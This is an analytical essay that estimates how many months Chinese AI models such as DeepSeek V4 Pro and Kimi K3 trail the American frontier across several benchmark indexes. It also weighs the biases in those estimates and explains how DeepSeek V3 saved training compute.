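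A lag can be measured as the time since the frontier passed the follower's current level, or as the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if leader and follower improve at the same speed. If the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower, 7 points behind, gains 10, the lag is six months by the first measure and more than eight months by the second.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both lags for Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that the Chinese company Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026. K3's preliminary ECI score of 155.5 was between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which had come out 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier, so the backward-looking lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 projected when a Chinese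 model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026. On the overall Chinese trend, this would happen in March 2027, a lag of eleven months. On the separate trends for Moonshot and its rival Z.ai, the lag would be a little under nine months. Epoch AI later gave K3 a higher score, 157.3, but this was still between the same two OpenAI models, so the backward-looking range did not change.

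When the frontier changes speed, a follower's lag can also change in points while staying the same in months. Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that ability had advanced by 6 points a year. A follower six months behind would have trailed by 3 points at the old speed and would trail by 7 at the new one. The claim that the controls freeze followers' distance from the frontier is about months, though points matter more to someone choosing between two models today.

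Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models seem inconsistent. Epoch AI found that between January 1 and May 28, 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points. But at 14 points a year, the frontier needs about seven months to gain 8 points (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9).

Most of the discrepancy comes from a lenient definition of catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI repeatedly draws random samples from its benchmark results, repeating some results and omitting others, and recalculates every model's score each time. If an open model scores higher than an older frontier model in at least 5 percent of these samples, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up. An open model that is probably, but not clearly, worse can therefore count. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to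 six. The 90 percent interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or roughly six to nine months of progress at the current speed, so the six-month lag is barely within the range.

Neither figure is wrong, but they measure different things. The four-month figure measures how recent a frontier model could be and still plausibly be no better than the best open one. The six-month figure is closer to what most readers will take "lag" to mean.

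### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026. By its own test results, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's tests put it on a level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. These are CAISI's results for V4 Pro and two of the American models it used for comparison:

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
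|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Natural science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
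| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro. CAISI calls these Elo scores, after the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On that scale, 200 points multiply the odds by 3.16, which CAISI presumably rounded to three. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, or by 12.5 if the factor for 200 points is exactly three.

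So if V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. If V4 Pro succeeds 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99 percent of the time. Scores on an easy test can therefore be almost the same, which is one reason the models' results barely differ on the three mathematics competitions.

The ratios for whole benchmarks are much smaller. GPT-5.5's odds are about 4.5 times V4 Pro's on PortBench, and only 1.5 times on SWE-Bench Verified. This is partly because a benchmark also contains tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can, which dilute the difference. But dilution probably can't explain a ratio as low as 1.5. V4 Pro seems to be closer to the frontier in some kinds of work than a single score of 800 implies, and further away in others. It beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, although its overall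 score was 199 points lower.

DeepSeek's report leaves out the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro trailed most. One is PortBench, a non-public CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. Another is the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which the ARC Prize Foundation has shown to only a few outsiders. The third is CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges that CAISI took from a university's training platform. DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro toward the better-known tests, or it may have reported the tests that favored it. Either would explain why the lag is two months on DeepSeek's benchmarks and eight on CAISI's.

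Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their AI newsletter, objected that these same three benchmarks account for the huge gap in CAISI's overall score. The weighting helps explain why. The cybersecurity and abstract reasoning benchmarks each count for a fifth of the total because they are the only ones in the table for their subjects, while three mathematics competitions share a fifth. PortBench counts for a tenth, half of software engineering's share. If CAISI applied its weights to these nine benchmarks, the three together made up half the total weight.

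Brand and Lambert also criticize each of the three benchmarks. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated the rest with item response theory. Outsiders can't check PortBench, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

Some of these objections have good answers. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones V4 Pro failed. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. Its scoring of ARC-AGI-2 lowered the American results too. A reader's comment on *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives official scores of 85 percent for GPT-5.5 and about 69 percent for Opus 4.6, both six points above CAISI's. The partial run on the hacking benchmark remains a weakness, since that one result may determine a fifth of the score.

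The best support for CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag comes from Epoch AI, which uses a different formula and mostly different tests. In its September 2026 data, V4 Pro has an ECI score of 149.2, close to GPT-5 (150.0) and the small model GPT-5.4 mini (149.3). CAISI also placed V4 Pro near those two models. GPT-5 was the first model to score higher than V4 Pro on Epoch AI's scale, and it came out eight and a half months before DeepSeek released V4 Pro.

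Brand and Lambert cite the ECI for a lag of three to seven months, but that range is for the best open-weight model at each date, and V4 Pro was not the best. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 151.0, less than two points above V4 Pro, and its lag by the same method was five months. The frontier had barely moved between August and mid-November 2025, so this small difference in score produced a difference of more than three months in lag. The uncertainty intervals for the two models overlap, and uncertainty in the scores alone can easily put an individual model's lag off by a few months. CAISI described V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, which does not establish that it was the most capable Chinese model overall.

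Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI and Epoch AI both test models in simple, standardized set-ups, with basic tools and a fixed budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Programmers use more elaborate software such as Claude Code, and AI developers train their models to work inside it. Better tools would raise scores, but it is unclear whether they would raise Chinese scores more than American ones. Brand and Lambert disagree about the size of the gap in real use, and Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead.

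### What a 2.7 percent gap means

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" and put it at 2.7 percent as of March 2026. The figure compares scores on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. Because the 2.7 percent is a difference in scores rather than time, it does not necessarily contradict a lag of eight months.

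Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means that voters should prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.556). This is a small lead, but 2.7 percent is the wrong way to express it, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent even though no votes had changed. GPT-4's 174-point lead over the best open-weight model in May 2023 was large by Arena's standards, but it corresponds to winning only about 73 percent of comparisons.

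The 39 points on Arena also can't be compared with the 460 points on CAISI's scale, though both are called Elo. Arena's points reflect the odds that a voter will prefer one model's answer to another's, while CAISI's reflect the odds of solving a task. If someone asks for a polite email or a summary of a news story, both models will probably do well, and the vote will depend on style. A model that fails twice as many difficult programming tasks as its rival may therefore score only slightly lower on Arena. Stanford HAI itself cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues which found that extra data from Arena can improve results on tests of the same type, so a high ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

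K3's measured lag also depends on the index. scaling01 calculated a backward-looking lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular combination of about ten tests, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Tests of AI agents and fairly short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, which doesn't account for how difficult each test is. scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability. That may be the better measure for a company choosing a model, but it is a poor guide to who can solve the hardest problems first.

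### Biases in the estimates

Public tests make followers look closer than they are, because any developer can train models to do well on them. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that the leading Chinese laboratories focus on benchmarks slightly more than American ones do, because they want to be seen as close behind the best closed models. He adds that it would be "incredibly naive" to explain their success by this focus. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and *How far behind are open models* found a lag nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones.

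Unreleased models have the same effect. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch. A comparison of public models misses such head starts, and scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the real gap. Chinese companies must also have unreleased models, but outsiders know less about them.

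Other biases make the lag look longer. A fixed token budget hurts a model that needs more tokens to reason through a problem, and scaling01 judges K3 less token-efficient than its American rivals. CAISI allowed one million tokens for PortBench and the hacking challenges and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified, weighting different kinds of token differently. Such a budget only partly distorts the comparison, because extra tokens use computing power, which Chinese companies are short of.

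Testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, but bugs in the hosts' software can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro itself on rented Nvidia chips. Testing more closed models than open ones can also exaggerate the lag. Scores depend partly on luck, so the larger group is more likely to include a model that reaches a given score early by chance.

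CAISI has an interest in finding a long Chinese lag. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and a long lag reflects well on them. When CAISI announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, it stressed that they lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption and might endanger US national security. Yet in 2026 it reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks it compared. CAISI probably would not have volunteered this if it only wanted to make American models look good.

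Chinese developers have the opposite interest. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. None of the 35 tests cybersecurity or work with very long documents, and 24 test either vision or work as an agent. Epoch AI has a smaller stake in the outcome, but Google DeepMind paid for the research behind the ECI and employs two of the paper's five authors. It is hard to see how these ties would bias the index for or against Chinese models in particular.

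## How far Chinese models have trailed, 2022 to 2026

The longest consistent record of the Chinese lag comes from Epoch AI and covers 2023 through December 2025. Chinese models trailed the American frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. American companies built every model that held the top position. For 2026, the nearest equivalent is Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models, since the best open-weight models have lately been Chinese. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months from January to May, or six by the stricter definition.

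### From ChatGPT to R1

Epoch's series starts after the controls did, and nearly every model that people now compare came out while the controls were in force, so a simple before-and-after comparison isn't possible. But Chinese companies were developing language models before the controls. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and the company had been releasing its GLM language models since March 2021, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

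OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has an ECI score of 125.8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released fifteen months later, scored 130, so the frontier moved slowly in this period. The maximum lag of fourteen months probably dates from then, when Chinese developers were still catching up to GPT-4.

DeepSeek narrowed the gap around the start of 2025. In December 2024 it released V3, a conventional language model that became famous for how little it cost to train. An updated V3 from March 2025 scored 136.5, almost exactly the same as OpenAI's o1-mini, which was then six months old.

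DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released on January 20, 2025, did better, scoring 139.3, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6) and o1 (142.7). OpenAI had released o1 five weeks earlier, so R1's lag was one month if we count from the first American model that scored higher. It was four months if we count from o1-mini, the last one R1 had overtaken, which is presumably how Epoch arrives at its minimum. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, puts R1 roughly eight months behind overall, though he grants that it matched some key features faster.

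R1 helped wipe $1 trillion off American technology stocks. Mowshowitz attributes much of the panic to people mistakenly comparing the cost of one DeepSeek training run with the entire budgets of American companies, and to R1 coming out just before a series of American releases. He writes that within two weeks it was clear that the American laboratories were still ahead. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) is harsher, saying that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

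### A flat half-year and what followed

In late July 2025, Alibaba released a reasoning version of its open-weight model Qwen3. It scored 145.3 on the ECI, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed only three months earlier. Chinese scores then rose no further that year. Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-Max also scored 145.3 in September, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6 in December. Google's Gemini 3 Pro meanwhile raised the frontier to 154. By the end of the year, these Chinese models were still at a level that o3 had reached more than eight months earlier.

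Each of these scores is uncertain by at least two points, so K2 Thinking may have been slightly better than Qwen3. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1 from August. K2 Thinking solved 56 percent of the programming problems in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 55 percent for V3.1 and 63 percent for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40 percent, the same as V3.1 and far below GPT-5's 74. It scored 93 percent on one mathematics competition, where GPT-5 scored 92, and 84 percent on another, where GPT-5 also scored 92.

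By April 2026, Chinese models' scores were rising again. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached 151, five months after the frontier did. DeepSeek released V4 Pro, which CAISI and Epoch AI both found to be about eight months behind the frontier.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that point and found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which had been released only four months before it, in February.

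Most of the apparent fall from eight months to six in under two months probably comes from one field, hacking, where the comparison is unreliable. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro have nearly the same scores on seven of the eight benchmarks that CAISI reports for both. For example, GLM-5.2 is two points better on SWE-Bench Verified and two points worse on the non-public PortBench. The exception is the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent and V4 Pro 32 percent, but CAISI had partly estimated the V4 Pro figure.

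Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would have put it only weeks behind. CAISI disagreed, based on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics problems, because scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it was running the model correctly.

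### Whether Kimi K3 caught up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, on July 16, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for at least another six months, and that Elon Musk had suggested this might take until early 2027. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

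The next day, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued this more fully in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, he wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lagged by six to eight months, and that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks".

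The figure can be reproduced from launch dates and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where K3 came third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. K3 launched 37 days after Fable 5 and 49 days after Opus 4.8, so its lag on that index was five to seven weeks. On Arena's ranking for building the visible part of websites, K3 beat every American model. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks but beat Fable 5 on only 12.

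Others estimated the lag at several months:

- scaling01, whose ECI estimate was 4.4 to 5.3 months, got 6.1 months by fitting trend lines through the American and Chinese frontiers and measuring the distance between them.
- Mowshowitz put it at four months at the very least, with a median guess of six.
- Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI, found K3 about as good at long coding sessions as the best public models from the first quarter of 2026, which were then between three and a half and six and a half months old.
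- The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt looked only at pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and estimated about eight months.

Mowshowitz quotes both Ball and Greenblatt. All four estimates give weight to factors that the indexes favoring K3 mostly leave out, including performance on very hard problems and the effort a model needs. On FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Moonshot ran every benchmark at K3's maximum effort setting, which uses many more tokens than American models typically need for similar tests.

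Part of the disagreement comes from converting differences in score into months. Fable 5 had an ECI score of 160, less than three points above the 157.3 that Epoch AI eventually gave K3. But the American model GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed K3's level in early March, and public American models had not improved much since. K3 was therefore close to the frontier in capability but still more than four months behind it. scaling01 suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models because the legal position on releasing them was uncertain. If so, K3 appeared to catch up partly because those models had not been released.

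Four to six months is the better estimate for general capability, because it comes from a scale that accounts for difficulty and because people who gave K3 difficult work reached similar figures. An estimate of "weeks" is defensible for web design and many everyday agent tasks. scaling01 also found that K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is useful for AI research.

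K3 was also less surprising than the reaction to it suggests. Mowshowitz points out that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. He lists ten earlier releases since R1 that prompted, or could have prompted, the same claim that China had caught up.

### The hacking tests

The most careful early test of K3 covered only cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI ran it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the launch.

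One part used ExploitBench, which consists of 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for each stage, from crashing the program to taking control of it. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The gap was largest at the last stage, running any code the attacker likes, which the best American models reached for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and K3 reached for none.

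The other part was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable American models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

These results fit Amodei's May estimate better than Fedasiuk's, although they do not measure the lag in months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released by late April, scored 41 percent on CAISI's slightly earlier run of ExploitBench, so K3 was probably at least three months behind in this kind of hacking. The testers call the assessment preliminary, and their overall cyber score for K3 is based only on ExploitBench.

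They also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the most each model could do. The public versions of those models refuse more requests. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so an ordinary user might have got more help with hacking from K3 than from a stronger American model.

### After the American releases of autumn

More large Chinese models followed within weeks. According to NDTV, Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8 Max Preview, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and said only Fable 5 was better. Moonshot then announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, which is the same size as K3 but has had further training.

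Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer to the top than any Chinese model before it, at least on the Artificial Analysis index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives its score as 55. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each had 53.

K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 was very uneven. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares the two models' results. The score rose from 13 to 67 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long command-line tasks, but only from 47 to 52 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and from 23 to 25 percent on a test of research-level physics. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at extended coding but trailed them by 25 and 30 points, respectively, at scientific computing. On one of Artificial Analysis's hacking benchmarks,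 K3.1 Pro scored 95 percent, up from K3's 58, so K3's weakness in that field may have been temporary.

News reports in these months described the gap as almost gone. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from October, put it at around 3 percent, though the next American release can widen it again.

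That happened in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, up from three points six weeks earlier. EconoTimes also cites a lag of 93 days on a newer scale, the Progress Index. This is the weakest of the lag figures here, because EconoTimes is a minor outlet and the Progress Index has little track record.

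GDPx, a harder test from SemiAnalysis, gives similar results. It has 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, biology, law and AI research, and the best model scored just 12 percent when SemiAnalysis launched the test on November 1. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3 percent and Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4 percent. The best models from any other company were two of Google's, which scored 10.9 and 10.1 percent, so every Chinese model tested scored below 10.1 percent. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the most advanced AI to matter most, which favors the leaders. However, safety filters stopped the American models from attempting some of the tasks, which lowered their scores.

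K3.1 Pro thus looked like a near-equal for only a few weeks. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might grow to as much as nine months.

### Level, distance and membership

The table gives the lag on the day of release. For the ECI rows, the American model is the first to score higher than the Chinese model.

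| Chinese model | Release | American model at that level | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | o1 (December 2024) | 1 | Epoch AI (ECI) |
| DeepSeek V3, updated | March 2025 | o1-mini (September 2024) | 6 | Epoch AI (ECI) |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | July 2025 | o3 (April 2025) | 3 | Epoch AI (ECI) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | o3 (April 2025) | 7 | Epoch AI (ECI) |
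| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5 | Epoch AI (ECI) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4 | scaling01 (ECI) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | a closed American model | 3 | EconoTimes (Progress Index) |

Chinese models have plainly kept improving under the controls. The best Chinese ECI score rose by 18 points in the eighteen months between R1 and K3, or about 12 points a year, only slightly slower than the American frontier's 14. In CAISI's tests, R1 solved 25 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified and GLM-5.2 solved 75 percent. The second half of 2025 did look like a freeze, but it lasted only months. Cloutier and colleagues, who dismissed R1, consider K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks on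 which Anthropic built its revenue.

The lag of Chinese models has clearly shrunk. It once reached fourteen months and has mostly been between three and eight since the start of 2025. But the shrinking seems to have happened early. R1, Qwen3, K2.6 and K3 were each China's best model on the ECI when they came out, with lags of one, three, five and four months respectively. These are the low points of the lag, and none since R1 has been lower.

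Other series of estimates are more favorable to China. CAISI's two estimates fell from eight months to six, though mostly because of hacking results. UK AISI found that, before K3, open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on short hacking tasks, down from six to ten the year before. Mowshowitz, who reports those figures, warns that open models do best on such tasks. On the longer network attack, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old.

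The lag in months can also shrink without the follower catching up in capability, if the frontier speeds up. At the frontier's old speed, a fourteen-month lag equalled about 7 ECI points. At its current speed, a seven-month lag equals about 8. Mowshowitz makes the same point when he writes that the gap now has fewer months but "the months are denser". By this reckoning, Chinese developers doubled their speed when the Americans did, but did not narrow the capability gap.

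So the claim that controls keep the gap from shrinking fails for the period up to early 2025, if we measure the gap in months. The evidence since then is inconclusive. The trends that scaling01 fitted in July are also inconclusive. Among Chinese labs, Moonshot was gaining 13.8 ECI points a year and Z.ai 16.2, while in the US OpenAI was gaining 14.3 and Anthropic at least 18.

The claim that no newcomer joins the leading group has held up best. No Chinese model has matched the overall frontier on the day of its release. K3.1 Pro came closest, scoring above OpenAI's and Google's flagships on one popular index and three points below Anthropic's. If the leading group includes every company with a model in the top handful, Moonshot belonged to it for a few weeks in October and November. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) still describes the frontier as a contest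 among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The leading group of open-weight developers has changed greatly, and at least six Chinese companies now belong to it or are close: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Meituan. Only Z.ai and Alibaba were already building large language models before October 2022. DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023. Xiaomi, best known for its phones, released its first MiMo model in 2025, and within a year the series accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 was among the three most used models there within weeks of its release in June 2026. Usage depends on price as well as quality, so the case for including Meituan is weaker than for the other five, whose models have all scored near the top of the open-weight rankings.

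## How developers train strong models with fewer chips

Rhodium estimates that Chinese companies built these models with about a sixth of the computing power available in the United States. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, is the best-documented case. DeepSeek published the model's methods and the chip-hours it took to train it, and five months later described how the export rules had affected the design.

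### How DeepSeek V3 saved compute

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a developer can save compute by using fewer parameters for each token. V3 does this with a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, the experts, plus one that every token passes through. For each token, a router scores the 256 experts, picks the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to higher scores. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main training run took about

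6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

If the model used all 671 billion parameters for every token, the total would be 18 times higher. The real saving is much smaller, because a model that used all its parameters would also perform better. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier studies to estimate that a mixture of experts gives about a twofold gain.

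The experts run on different chips, so if the router favors a few experts, the other chips sit idle. Developers used to discourage this with a penalty during training, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts the scores the router uses to choose experts. After each training step, it slightly lowers the score of every overloaded expert and slightly raises the score of every underused one.

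DeepSeek's second technique saves memory. While writing an answer, a model keeps a set of numbers for every token it has read, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. V3 stores a compressed version and reconstructs what it needs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that V3 uses 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A 100,000-token document therefore takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52. This does little for the main training run, but it makes the model cheaper to run for users. It also helps with reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model writes huge numbers of practice answers and learns from the successful ones.

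DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory the numbers need and in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits can represent only 256 different values, so when numbers share a scale, one very large number can make the small ones lose most of their detail. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale, which limits an outlier's effect to its group. Rounding errors also build up when a chip adds thousands of products, and they reached nearly 2 percent in one of DeepSeek's tests. To reduce them, the software regularly moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip. In trials on two smaller models, the 8-bit version's prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit version's.

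The last group of techniques deals with communication between chips. Within a server, the H800's slowed links carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. A mixture of experts communicates heavily because each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts. Without countermeasures, V3's training would have needed about as much time for communication as for calculation.

DeepSeek's servers hold eight chips each, and the links between servers are slower than those inside them. The router therefore chooses experts in at most four servers for any token. The token travels to each of those servers once, and the faster internal links pass it to the chips that hold the chosen experts. A scheduling method called DualPipe lets the chips process one batch of text while they send and receive data for another. DeepSeek also avoided splitting single multiplications across several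 chips during training, a common practice that works badly without fast links.

V3's main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, which works out to 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second. That is slightly below the typical rate for an H100, so DeepSeek's figures are plausible. The rate also suggests that V3 was cheap to train mainly because it needed few operations, since DeepSeek's chips weren't unusually fast.

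### V3's compute and cost compared with OpenAI's

The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens for Moonshot's K2, so its training took about as many operations as V3's. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* has rough estimates for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Release | Training operations | Multiple of V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
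| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 19 |

The figure for GPT-4.5 may be too low, since Epoch AI has also estimated the model's training compute at over 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That would mean GPT-5 used less than 20 to 30 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.

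The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 is an estimate of what its training would have cost on rented chips. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million H800-hours by an assumed price of $2 an hour. The estimate covers the main run, an extension that taught the model to handle longer texts, and a brief final stage. DeepSeek's report says the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips.

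Training V3 took 2,048 chips about 57 days. Renting those chips for a whole year, to leave time for experiments, would cost $36 million at DeepSeek's price. Experiments used most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. V3's $5.6 million should be compared with the cost of a single training run, not with the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and training that year. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI uses a figure of about $200 million, which is about 36 times V3's cost.

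### How fast the compute requirement falls

V3 is one example of a general trend. Better algorithms and training data keep reducing the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better data may account for most of it.

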